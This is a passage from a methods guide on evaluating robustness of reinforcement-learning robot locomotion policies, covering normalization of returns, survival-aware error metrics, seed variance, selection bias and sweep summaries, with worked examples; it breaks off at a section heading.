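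Suppose an 11.6 kg robot carries 9 kg in its usual posture, and its joint torques grow in proportion to the total weight. The torques rise by a factor of 20.6/11.6 = 1.78, so a penalty on squared torque rises by a factor of 1.78² = 3.15. If the tracking reward totals 1,000 over a rollout and the penalty totals 50 without the load, the return is 950. With the load, the penalty rises to 158 and the return falls by 11 per cent to 842, even though the robot follows its commands exactly as well as before.

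An early fall usually lowers the return because the robot has less time to collect reward. But if the penalties outweigh the tracking reward, each additional step lowers the return, so an early fall raises it.

Queeney and colleagues avoided the penalties by scoring only the velocity-tracking part of the return, normalized to between 0 and 1. Such a score still mixes tracking accuracy with survival. With the tracking term that Rudin and colleagues used, and no reward after a fall, a robot could score 0.5 either by tracking perfectly and falling halfway through or by staying up with a constant error of about 0.42 m/s. Readers need the survival rate to distinguish these cases.

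### Errors that leave out the falls

A robot that has fallen is no longer tracking anything, so many studies calculate tracking error only for the time before a fall, or only for rollouts without one. This makes a policy that falls often look better than it is, because the falls tend to remove its hardest runs from the average.

Suppose policies C and D face the same 100 starts under a heavy load. C falls in 60 runs and has an average error of 0.10 m/s in the other 40. D never falls. Its error is also 0.10 m/s in the 40 runs that C survived, but 0.30 m/s in the 60 where C fell, so its overall average is 0.22 m/s. If the score averages error only over runs without a fall, C looks more than twice as accurate as D, although D did at least as well from every start.

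*Retargeting Matters* (2025), a study of humanoids that imitate human movements, computes its errors over the frames in which the policy is still "alive". *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* pools the time steps before failure, so a run that ends after 2 seconds counts a tenth as much as one that lasts 20. However, the error in its main results comes from normal conditions, where nearly every run survives, while the survival score mostly reflects extreme conditions and pushes. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, the errors cover only robots that survived for 5 seconds, so readers also need the survival rate to interpret them.

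Filtering can cause a similar problem. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation* removes outliers from each method's errors before summarizing them. In a robustness test, a filter like this could remove the stumbles the test is supposed to find.

One remedy is to keep the simulation running after a failure. *GenTrack* (2026) turns off each method's own stopping rule and runs every trial to the end of the movement the robot is copying.

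*Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) instead gives every failed run a fixed error of one:

η = (1 − f) ē + f

Here ē is the average tracking error over the run, and f is 1 if the robot's base hits the ground and 0 otherwise. C scores 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 = 0.64 and D scores 0.22, so D is better. The size of the penalty reflects a judgement of how bad a fall is. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.5 m/s has a velocity error of 0.5, which is half the penalty for trying to walk and falling.

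The experimenter can also compare two policies on only the starts that both survived, and report each policy's survival rate alongside the result. C and D would then have equal accuracy on those starts, with survival rates of 40 and 100 per cent respectively.

### Four ways to normalize a return

A return of 600 is hard to interpret on its own, so normalising rescales it using stated reference scores. In the table, J is the policy's return at the test condition.

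| Normalization | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | J / J_max | What share of the maximum return did the policy get? |
| Own nominal score | J / J_nominal | How much of its ordinary performance did the policy keep? |
| Shared floor and ceiling | (J − J_floor) / (J_ceiling − J_floor) | Where is the policy on a fixed scale from useless to good? |
| Reference policy | (J − J_floor) / (J_ref − J_floor) | How much of what seems achievable at this condition did it achieve? |

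The shared ceiling stays the same throughout a sweep, but J_ref changes with the test condition because it is the return of a policy trained at that condition. The regret, J_ref − J, is how far the tested policy's return J falls below J_ref.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which terrains to train on and tests it on six terrains in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. It normalises returns by dividing them by 300, the maximum for the task. Average returns ranged from 294 on the basic terrain to −39 on one with pits, which become 0.98 and −0.13 after division. Dividing by a fixed maximum is easy to reproduce and never changes a ranking. But zero on this scale doesn't correspond to a useless policy, and a low score could mean either a poor policy or a nearly impassable terrain.

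Two reference scores help compare returns across tasks with very different rewards. *RN-D* (2026) sets the score of a random policy to 0 and that of TD3, a standard learning algorithm, to 1. TD3 gets 3,226 on Hopper and 10,574 on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, so a return of 3,226 becomes 1.00 on Hopper but 0.32 on HalfCheetah. An algorithm that outperforms TD3 scores above 1.

The choice of floor matters because a walking robot that takes random actions soon falls, while one that stands still can collect a lot of reward. Under Rudin and colleagues' tracking term, standing still at a command of 0.5 m/s earns 37 per cent of the maximum. *CopyQuad* (2026), which trains four-legged robots to copy gaits from video, reports a joint-angle error of 28 to 30 degrees for a policy that does nothing. A trained policy with an error near that has learned little of use.

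### A worked example

Suppose policies A and B have nominal returns of 1,000 and 800. With 9 kg added, A gets 600 and B gets 560. A reference policy trained with the 9 kg load gets 650, and a useless policy gets 50. The table also assumes a fixed maximum of 1,200 and a shared ceiling of 1,000.

| Score with 9 kg added | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 600 | 560 |
| Fixed maximum | 0.50 | 0.47 |
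| Own nominal score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Shared floor and ceiling | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Reference policy | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 50 | 90 |

A scores higher than B under the load. B looks more robust only when each policy is compared with its own nominal score, because B's nominal score was lower and it had less return to lose. A's return fell by 400, but even the policy trained for this load would have scored only 50 higher than A, so little of the loss was avoidable.

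Another weakness of the own-nominal ratio is that it depends on where the reward function puts zero. Subtracting 500 from every return doesn't change how the robots walk, but it makes both ratios 0.20. Subtracting 550 makes them 0.11 for A and 0.04 for B, which reverses the original order. The scores with a floor don't change, because the constant cancels out.

Within a single condition, scoring A and B on the same scale doesn't change their order. The reference policy is useful for comparing conditions. Suppose A also gets 600 on a 10-degree slope, where a policy trained on that slope gets 950 and the floor is again 50. A's score is then 0.61 on the slope and 0.92 under the load. A's raw return is the same in both conditions, but A has much more room to improve on the slope.

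### Worst-case scores over a grid

Studies of robust reinforcement learning often score a policy by its lowest return over a grid of physical parameters. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, varied mass, friction and sometimes a third parameter, and normalized the lowest return v as

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3 is trained only at the default parameters, while M2TD3 is a version of TD3 trained against the worst parameters an adversary can find. A method scores 0 if its worst case is no better than TD3's, and 1 if it improves on TD3's worst case as much as M2TD3 does.

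IWOCS repeatedly looks for the condition where the current policy does worst and trains another policy for it. One variant averaged 2.04 over eleven tests, which the IWOCS paper describes as a 2.04-fold improvement over M2TD3. But each score is measured in units of the gap between two other methods, so it isn't a ratio of returns, and a small gap produces large scores. Two Hopper tests, with scores of 6.52 and 4.94, account for about half of the total. Without them the average is 1.22.

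Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson applied the same formula to average returns over the grid. M2TD3 scored −1.00 in three tests because it did worse than TD3 in them. The absolute value in the denominator means a higher score is better even when the robust method does worse than the ordinary one.

The two reference scores are uncertain. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) also sets TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1. In one of its tables, the spread over ten seeds on a humanoid task is 2.27 for TD3 and 3.32 for M2TD3, both more than twice the gap between the reference scores. Raw scores help readers judge such results, and Zouitine and colleagues published them for RRLS alongside the normalized ones.

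A raw worst case can also mislead, because the condition with the lowest return may not be the one where the policy falls furthest short of the reference. If a policy gets 90 where the reference gets 100, and 500 where the reference gets 900, its return is lowest in the first condition. But its regret there is only 10, compared with 400 in the second.

### A reference policy is an estimate

A policy trained at the test condition doesn't necessarily show the best performance possible there, because training can fail to find the best policy, and training at another condition sometimes works better.

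Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, tested this on 60 variants of Atari games: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They rebuilt the games on small grids so that a program could list every state and the probability of moving from one to another. They made noisy versions by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5 to these probabilities, then rescaling them to sum to one. Other variants changed an opponent's behavior, such as by letting PacMan's ghosts teleport.

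One group of agents trained in the game with added noise and another in the original, and both then played the noisy game. Most of the agents learned a table of values instead of a neural network. These trained for 1,000 episodes each, and their results are averages over 500 agents. The paper reports that in "several cases" the agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than those trained with it. A smaller check with neural networks on PacMan, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes, gave consistent results.

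Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. Where the noise-free agents did worse, the two groups had tended to try different actions in different states. Where both groups had explored much the same states and actions, the noise-free agents did as well or better. The evidence is a little unclear, because the paper also reports positive correlations between the difference in exploration and the reward gap (0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong). Given how the paper defines the gap, a positive correlation implies the opposite relationship, so one of the signs is probably reversed.

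Small grid games differ greatly from walking robots, but Packer and colleagues noticed something similar in their control tasks. Policies trained with randomized physics sometimes did better in the fixed version than policies trained on that version, perhaps because the variation made training more stable. A robot that starts training with 9 kg on its back could have similar trouble if it falls too often to learn a good gait.

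J_ref therefore can't exceed the best possible return, but it may be well below it. So, apart from sampling error, J_ref − J is a lower bound on the true regret. Cho and colleagues define regret using the optimal policy, which they note is unknown in complex environments. They describe the highest return observed on a task as one substitute.

The same idea works in a sweep, where the reference is the best return that any policy has achieved at the test condition, whatever it trained on. If a new policy gets 700 with the 9 kg load, A's score falls from 0.92 to 0.85 and B's from 0.85 to 0.78. The new policy should be retested with fresh evaluation seeds, because the highest of many noisy averages is likely to be too high. A score above 1 shows that the reference is too weak, so it is better not to clip scores at 1.

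Reference policies also take time to train. Ten loads with five training seeds each require 50 training runs, or about 17 hours at the twenty minutes per run that Rudin and colleagues needed. It is faster to train one set of policies on the whole test range, as Queeney and colleagues did when they extended the added mass to 9 kg. These policies provide a reference at every load, though a policy trained for a single load might do better at that load.

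### What to report with a normalized return

*RN-D* prints the random and TD3 returns for each running task, so a reader can convert a score of 0.80 on Hopper back into a return of about 2,585. To make a sweep reproducible in this way, a paper needs to state:

- the raw return and survival rate at every test value
- the reward function with all its weights, and which terms the score includes
- the length of a rollout, any discount, and how the score treats the time after a fall
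- the normalization formula, with the floor and reference returns at every test value
- the algorithm, training conditions, number of steps and number of seeds behind each reference policy
- any clipping, and whether normalization comes before or after averaging

The order of averaging can matter a lot. If the floor is zero and a policy gets 90 in one condition where the reference gets 100, and 500 in another where the reference gets 900, normalising each return before averaging gives a score of 0.73, while averaging the returns first gives 0.59.

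## Differences between training runs

A sweep tests one policy, but readers usually want to know about the method that produced it, such as a new adaptation module or a wider training range. Two runs of the same method with different training seeds can finish with nearly equal returns, yet produce one policy that walks with a 9 kg payload and another that falls.

### Why policies agree in training and differ outside it

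Training adjusts a network only in response to situations the simulator produces. If the simulator never samples a load above 3 kg, a policy's behavior at 9 kg has no effect on its reward, so training doesn't favor a policy that can handle 9 kg over one that can't.

The knee offsets of a loaded robot show how this can happen. With a gain of 25, the 11.6 kg robot from the torque calculation needs about 0.0275 radians of extra offset per kilogram of load in a trot. Suppose two policies both estimate the load m correctly, but one has learned the straight line 0.0275m and the other the curve 0.25 tanh(0.11m), which flattens as m grows. Up to 3 kg, their offsets differ by at most 0.003 radians, far too little to affect the return. At 9 kg, the curved policy's offset is 0.06 radians, or about 3 degrees, too small, and its robot sags. The initial network weights alone may determine which function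 a run learns.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They studied models that label or predict, for example in medical imaging and language processing, not controllers. They changed something arbitrary, such as the random seed, checked that held-out accuracy stayed the same, and then compared the models on stress tests, where the models often behaved very differently.

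D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data lead all identically trained models to the same mistake. A payload sweep with several training seeds can distinguish the two. If every run fails at 9 kg, either the policies can't learn what the load requires from the training range or no policy could carry it. If two runs in five succeed, the method can produce a policy that carries the load, but not reliably. Widening the training range is the obvious remedy for a structural failure. For underspecification, it may be enough to test each policy under heavy loads and keep one that succeeds.

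The evidence from control comes mostly from tasks other than walking. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. Scores varied much more on unseen starting states than on the ones used in training, although both came from the same distribution. (What they call "training seeds" are those starting states, not separate training runs.)

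*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) trained networks to predict how simulated objects move. One experiment trained an ordinary network on a narrow range of orientations, then tested it on objects moved and rotated out of that range. In the first run, the worst error outside the range was 157 times the error inside it. That was the highest ratio of the five runs; the lowest was 19 and the median was 24.8.

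### Separating training luck from rollout luck

Let y be the score of one rollout. It differs from the method's average μ for two reasons:

y = μ + a + ε

Here a is the amount by which this training run is better or worse than the method's average, and ε is the luck of this particular rollout. Write σ_seed² for the variance of a and σ_rollout² for the variance of ε. Now train S policies and test each in E rollouts. The average contains S independent values of a and S × E independent values of ε, and the variance of an average of n independent values is their variance divided by n. So the variance of the mean score is

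σ_seed²/S + σ_rollout²/(S·E)

E appears only in the second term. All the rollouts of one policy share the same a, so running more of them can't average it out.

Take a method with a true success rate of 65 per cent. A single rollout either succeeds or fails, so σ_rollout is √(0.65 × 0.35) = 0.48, or 48 points. With 1,024 rollouts of one policy, the standard error from rollout luck is 48/32 = 1.5 points. If training runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty about the method is nearly seven times as large:

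| Training runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 205 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 |

Dividing the same total of about 1,024 rollouts among five policies cuts the error by more than half. With five policies, even unlimited rollouts would leave an error of 4.5 points. *CARO* ran 1,024 rollouts per context but tested one fixed checkpoint per method, so its precision applies to those particular policies.

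The variance of the policies' average scores, minus the σ_rollout²/E due to rollout luck alone, estimates σ_seed². *Visible Touch* (2026) reports per-seed results for policies that imitate demonstrations of manipulation tasks. On one set of tasks, three runs of a baseline succeeded in 84.5, 73.5 and 90.5 per cent of trials. The paper gives a standard deviation of 7.0 points, which describes only these three runs. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three, the usual correction when estimating the spread of future runs, gives 8.6 points.

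*SAGE* (2026), which plans pushes that move a block to a target, gives an opposite example. At its longest planning horizon, three training runs succeeded in 97, 95 and 89 of 150 trials. The standard deviation of their success rates is 2.8 points, whereas chance variation between rollouts alone would give about 4. The estimate of σ_seed² is therefore negative and by convention reported as zero. But three runs are too few to rule out a real difference of a few points, and these runs repeated only part of the training, since all three used the same world model, the network that predicts the effects of pushes.

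Each training run with a new seed should repeat every step that someone using the method would have to repeat. In reinforcement learning this includes collecting the data, because the robot's behavior determines what it experiences. Five runs that continue from the same pretrained checkpoint share the effects of chance in that checkpoint's training, so their spread will probably underestimate the variation between full training runs.

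### Contexts add a third kind of variation

The spread between runs usually varies over a sweep. Policies might all succeed at 2 kg but have success rates ranging from 10 to 95 per cent at 9 kg. Estimating σ_seed at each load shows the load at which the runs begin to differ, which can be as informative as the drop in the mean.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources in a small grid world where an agent has to find and pick up a ball. The study trained 30 agents with a memory network and 30 without, and tested each on 64 fixed maps. It then repeated the tests three times with new evaluation seeds. For the average over n_s training seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests per map, the variance is

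σ_seed²/n_s + σ_seed×map²/(n_s n_m) + σ_noise²/(n_s n_m n_r) + σ_map²/n_m

The second term covers maps that suit some runs better than others. In a payload sweep, the corresponding term would be large if policies performed alike at light loads but differently at heavy ones. The last term covers maps that are hard for every agent. It cancels in a comparison of two methods on the same maps, but it matters for a claim about new maps.

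The agents with memory succeeded in 84.0 per cent of tests on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 8.7 points. Those without memory succeeded in 58.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Evaluation noise accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between runs for the agents with memory and 37 per cent for those without, so most of the variance came from real differences between runs, which more testing wouldn't have removed.

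The maps were the largest single source of variation. For the agents without memory, σ_map² was 0.091, so testing on 64 maps leaves a standard error of 3.8 points in any estimate of performance on maps in general, however many agents the experimenter trains. The same limitation would apply to a robot tested on 64 randomly generated patches of rough ground. More training runs would mainly improve the estimate for those patches, so a much better estimate for rough ground as a whole would require more patches.

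### What three or five seeds can detect

Reveron-Fonseca credits Henderson and others (2018) with showing that deep reinforcement learning results can change with the seed, and Colas and others (2018) with using this to calculate how many seeds an experiment needs. Given the spread between runs and the gap worth finding, the calculation gives the number of seeds that would reveal the gap most of the time. This table instead starts from the number of seeds and gives the true gap between two methods that a standard t-test at the 5 per cent level would detect four times in five. It assumes that each method's runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it ignores rollout noise.

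| Training seeds per method | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 31 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 |

So three seeds are enough to show that one method works and another hardly does, but not that a method improves success from 70 to 78 per cent. If the policies differ more outside the training range, the spread there may be 20 points instead of 10, which would double all the gaps in the table.

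Reveron-Fonseca calculated that, in the grid world, 3 pairs of runs would detect a gap of 20 points, 11 pairs a gap of 10, and 43 pairs a gap of 5. Testing each agent three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 pairs to 36. Three pairs are too few to detect a 20-point gap, because the calculation uses a normal approximation, which treats the spread between runs as known. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of that spread, and a t-test that allows for this would need a gap of more than 30 points.

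When each method is trained only once, even a large difference between methods can reverse with another seed. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) compared three models that predict the motion of a simulated pendulum. One model had the lowest error in the first run, 0.391, but the highest with a second training seed, 1.261.

Agreement between a few runs is still some evidence. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) measured how much reward three families of robot bodies keep when they train without being reset to a starting pose. The families ranked in the same order for all three seeds. If the order were random each time, all three seeds would agree in one of every 36 experiments on average.

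### Five pairs of models on a pushing task

Wang also repeated a whole comparison outside the training range five times, each time training a new pair of models with new data and new initial weights. The task was to push a simulated block to a target pose, and the training data covered only some orientations. One model in each pair was equivariant, which means that rotating its input rotates its prediction by the same angle, whatever its weights. The other was an ordinary network without this property. A planner used each model to choose the pushes. Wang measured how much larger the final error in the block's angle was at unseen orientations than at familiar ones.

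| Pair | Equivariant model (degrees) | Ordinary model (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | +10.3 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +10.7 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +7.1 |
| 4 | −3.8 | +4.5 |
| 5 | −1.0 | +15.2 |
| Mean | −1.0 | +9.6 |

A single run of the ordinary model could have given any result from 4.5 to 15.2 degrees, but the ordinary model lost more accuracy in every pair of runs. Wang gives 95 per cent intervals of −2.4 to 0.5 degrees for the equivariant model and 6.1 to 13.1 for the ordinary one. Wang calculated these by multiplying the standard error by 1.96, which is too small a factor for five runs. The t distribution gives a factor of 2.78, which widens the intervals to −3.0 to 1.1 and 4.6 to 14.5, but they still don't overlap.

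All five ordinary models failed to about the same extent outside the training range, though, which looks more like a structural failure than underspecification. Their average error at unseen orientations was 23.2 degrees, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. The errors varied more at familiar orientations, where the standard deviation must have been at least 2.4 degrees, because the difference between the two errors had a standard deviation of 4.0.

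This is good evidence that the type of model caused the contrast in this task. It doesn't show how much walking policies differ from run to run under a heavy load. The task doesn't require balance, and the controller was a planner using a learned model instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A pushed block also behaves the same way whichever direction it faces, and the equivariant model had this symmetry built in. No equally simple symmetry relates a robot carrying 3 kg to one carrying 9 kg.

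### Resampling training runs

A bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs and draws new samples from them. For a sweep with five training seeds, the steps are:

1. Draw five policies at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each policy drawn, take its whole curve, with its scores at every load.
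3. Average the five curves.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. At each load, the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages is the interval.

A common mistake is to pool the rollouts from all the policies and resample those. Five policies with 1,024 rollouts each give 5,120 rollouts, and in the example above the resulting standard error would be 0.7 points instead of 4.5. This treats each rollout as independent evidence about the method, but the rollouts come from only five training runs.

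Benchmarks with several tasks often use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task. This makes sense when each task has its own policies. In a payload sweep, each policy is tested at every load, so its scores should be resampled together. If one run is better than the others at all ten loads, resampling each load separately partly averages out its advantage, and the interval for the average over loads can be up to three times too narrow. Stratifying by robot is still useful in a sweep that covers, for example, two robots with separately trained policies.

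No form of resampling helps much with very few runs. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and the average of a resample cannot be lower than the worst run observed. Percentile intervals from three or five runs therefore tend to be too narrow.

### Interquartile means

One unusual run can dominate the mean of five runs. Agarwal and others (2021) recommended reporting an interval with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) defines the interquartile mean for five seeds as the mean of the middle three scores. Cho and colleagues report it alongside the mean and median for their walking and maze tasks. With three seeds, common software discards nothing and returns the ordinary mean, because a quarter of three runs is less than one run.

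Ignoring an outlying training run can be sensible when comparing learning algorithms, but it is riskier when testing generalization. If five policies succeed in 91, 90, 88, 87 and 20 per cent of trials with a 9 kg load, the mean is 75 per cent and the interquartile mean is 88 per cent. The interquartile mean leaves out the training run that produced a robot likely to fall, which is probably what a buyer most needs to know about.

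The interquartile mean should be calculated separately at each load. Ten loads and five seeds give 50 scores, and the lowest quarter will come mainly from the heaviest loads, so an interquartile mean over all 50 would drop most of the results from outside the training range.

### Comparing methods cell by cell

When a sweep covers a grid, such as five loads by five terrains, two methods can be compared within each cell. Both should be tested with the same terrain, starting states and pushes. Otherwise one method may look better because its terrain happened to be easier.

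Giving both methods the same training seeds helps much less. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, both types of agent trained with the same 30 seeds. The reported interval for the average gap implies that the gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is about what two unrelated sets of runs with the same spreads would give. The same seed sets different initial weights in two different networks, so paired runs share little random variation that could cancel out.

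The more cells a study tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. With 25 independent cells and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 72 per cent. Holm's correction limits this risk. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

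Wang applied Holm's correction to a separate experiment on prediction error, a grid of 25 cells that varied the amount of training data and how far the world departed from perfect symmetry. The equivariant model had the lower error outside the training range in 24 cells, but none of the differences was significant after correction. Wang used a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each pair's difference is as likely to favor one as the other, so the test compares the observed average with the averages from every possible combination of signs. Five pairs have 32 combinations, so even if all five favor the same method, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which wouldn't be significant even if only one cell were tested. Six pairs can reach 0.031, but at least ten are needed to pass Holm's first threshold of 0.002 for 25 cells.

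In the remaining cell, the ordinary model had a slightly lower median error than the equivariant one with five seeds (0.751 against 0.778). When Wang ran ten seeds, the equivariant model had the lower error (0.772 against 0.797). The p-value was 0.53, so the result is best read as a tie.

Winning 24 cells out of 25 is still strong evidence in that experiment, because it trained new models for every cell. It would be much weaker evidence in a sweep of frozen policies, where the same five policies appear in every cell and one lucky training run could decide the outcome in most of them. A better plan for a sweep is to choose one or two main comparisons before looking at the results, such as average success between 6 and 9 kg, and use the other cells to explain the results of those comparisons.

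### Selecting seeds, checkpoints and settings

Reporting the best of several training runs raises the score even if the method hasn't improved. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 65 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three runs averages 73 per cent, the best of five 77 and the best of ten 80. A team that runs its own method ten times and a competitor's three times, and reports the best of each, gives its own method an advantage of about 7 points. The increase is larger for less consistent methods, since their best runs are further above their average.

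Someone who needs one policy for one robot has good reason to pick the best run. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability*, for example, uses its RoboGauge score to choose the best of three seeds. The chosen policy then needs a new test with fresh evaluation seeds, and its score describes only that policy. Choosing by return within the training range may not help much with heavy loads, because runs with equal returns in that range can perform differently under heavy loads.

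Scores can also vary between checkpoints, the sets of weights saved at intervals during a single training run. Cho and colleagues found that maze agents oscillated after converging, and therefore reported results from an earlier point in training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 65 per cent and the experimenter tests each in 100 rollouts. The best will score about 72 per cent by luck alone. With 1,024 rollouts each, the best will score about 67 per cent.

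Fresh rollouts remove that bias, but not the bias from choosing a checkpoint by its results on the test conditions. If an experimenter keeps the checkpoint that does best at 9 kg, that load has influenced the choice of policy, even though no robot carried it in training. The score at 9 kg is then no longer a fair estimate of how the policy would do at a load that wasn't used in training or selection.

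Reveron-Fonseca used a procedure that avoids both problems. In the second part of the study, the author selected the checkpoint from each run that did best on 32 validation maps. The final scores came from 64 new maps, used only once, after the analysis was finalized. The author chose learning rates using three seeds that were excluded from the final comparison. For a payload sweep, the equivalent is to make every choice using loads within the training range, then test heavier loads once at the end. If some choices do use loads beyond the training range, the paper should state which loads, since they are no longer held out.

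Tuning the training settings usually offers the most room for selection, because there are so many combinations to try. Töpperwien and colleagues trained four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data, using 64 combinations of two settings for each algorithm and five seeds per combination. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the best combination for GCIQL had a success rate of 0.70, but the average over all 64 was 0.34, and only 3 per cent came within a tenth of the best score. For CRL, the best was 0.83, the average was 0.67, and 66 per cent came within a tenth of its best score.

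The difference between 0.70 and 0.34 is partly due to some settings working better than others and partly due to luck from picking the highest of 64 noisy scores. Five new training runs at the chosen setting would show how much of the difference is luck. A fair comparison between two methods also requires similar tuning budgets, and a small budget would probably lower GCIQL's scores more than CRL's.

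To choose a single checkpoint for further training, Töpperwien and colleagues took the best combination of settings, then the seed whose score was closest to that combination's interquartile mean. This rule also works well for choosing a policy for a video or hardware demonstration, because it selects a typical run instead of the luckiest.

### When the mean describes no policy

Suppose five training runs produce policies that succeed in 96, 95, 94, 6 and 4 per cent of trials with a 9 kg load. Three policies almost always succeed and two almost always fall, so neither the mean of 59 per cent nor the interquartile mean of 65 per cent is close to any policy's success rate. The median of 94 per cent doesn't reflect the two policies that fall. Such a split could occur if some training runs settled on a gait that tolerates extra weight and others on one that doesn't.

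A performance profile shows such a split by giving, for each possible score, the share of runs that did at least that well. Here all the runs reach a success rate of 4 per cent, and 80 per cent of them reach 6 per cent. Above 6 per cent, the profile stays flat at 60 per cent until the score gets to 94 per cent, because no runs scored in between. If all five policies had succeeded 59 per cent of the time, the profile would stay at 100 per cent up to a score of 59 per cent and then drop to zero.

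Evidence that runs split into two groups has to come from their scores, because dividing them into passes and failures creates two groups even when the scores form a single cluster. Reveron-Fonseca classed a task as learned once an agent passed a threshold in two consecutive tests. Repeating the tests with new evaluation seeds changed the classification for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, although their weights were the same.

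Averaging across training runs can also change the shape of a sweep. For example, five policies might never fall with loads up to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 kg respectively, and always fall with another kilogram. Each policy's success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero in one step, at a load that depends on the training run, but the mean falls by 20 points per kilogram from 5 to 10 kg. A reader who sees only the mean might wrongly expect a robot to become gradually less reliable and give some warning before it fails.

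The simplest safeguard is to plot each training run as a thin line and draw the mean on top. Five or ten lines fit on one graph, and they show whether the runs decline together, split into groups or drop at different loads. For a grid, a table of each seed's score in each cell serves the same purpose and lets other researchers calculate their own intervals.

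## Turning a sweep into a few numbers

A plot with one line per training run shows nearly everything that a payload sweep measured. But plots are hard to compare across papers, and a sweep over several axes doesn't fit on one, so researchers reduce the results to a few numbers. Every summary gives some conditions more weight than others, so the choice of summary can change which of two methods ranks higher, even though the rollouts are the same.

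### Two curves, several rankings

Suppose two policies, E and F, have these success rates in a payload sweep:

| Load (kg) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (%) | 99 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 85 | 40 | 5 |
| F (%) | 90 | 89 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 70 | 50 |

E is nearly perfect up to 6 kg and then collapses. F sometimes falls even without a load, but gets worse slowly. The common summaries disagree about which is better:

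| Summary | E | F | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint at a 90% threshold | 8 kg | 2 kg | E |
| Breakpoint at a 60% threshold | 10 kg | 12 kg | F |
| Area under the curve, 0 to 12 kg | 78.3 | 80.8 | F |
| Area under the curve, 0 to 8 kg | 96.3 | 87.3 | E |
| Mean over the seven loads | 74.6 | 79.3 | F |
| Mean weighted towards heavy loads | 59.8 | 73.4 | F |
| Worst load | 5 | 50 | F |
| Mean of the worst quarter (two loads) | 22.5 | 60.0 | F |

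The breakpoint is the load at which success first falls below a stated threshold. It is easy to understand, but it depends only on where the curve crosses the threshold. F's 90 per cent breakpoint is 2 kg because its success rate falls from 90 to 89 per cent there, and the breakpoint would still be 2 kg if the rate dropped to zero. Reporting breakpoints at two or three thresholds gives some idea of how steep the decline is.

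A sweep that ends before the policy fails gives only a lower limit for the breakpoint. In hardware tests for *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, a robot carried 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kg in two runs each without falling, although training had added at most about 1.7 kg to the trunk. If two runs are enough to establish a pass, its breakpoint is above 5.9 kg. But two runs are weak evidence, since a policy that falls in half its runs would still pass both a quarter of the time.

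*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) divides the area under the curve by the width of the tested range and calls the result Robust-AUC. This equals the average score if every value in the range is equally likely, so the choice of range determines how much each value counts. Ending the sweep at 8 kg instead of 12 gives E the higher Robust-AUC. The mean over tested loads is similar but also depends on their spacing. Adding tests at 9 and 11 kg would lower E's mean considerably but hardly change the area under its curve.

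*RORL* (2022), which presents a method for training policies on recorded data, uses both an equally weighted mean and one that emphasizes large disturbances. The second multiplies the score at the smallest disturbance by 1, the next by 2 and so on, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. With seven loads, the heaviest counts seven times as much as the lightest. Both weightings are arbitrary, since even equal weights amount to assuming that a 12 kg load is as common as no load. Zouitine and colleagues explain in the IWOCS paper that expected performance weights each configuration by its probability, while more critical applications may call for the worst case.

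The full curve is still useful for explaining a summary. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) tested three methods on swinging a simulated pendulum upright. Two learned the task, and the gap between them widened as the disturbance grew. The third never learned it, so its poor score under a strong disturbance wasn't a failure of robustness, but a single score at the strongest disturbance would not have shown this.

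### Worst cells and worst fractions

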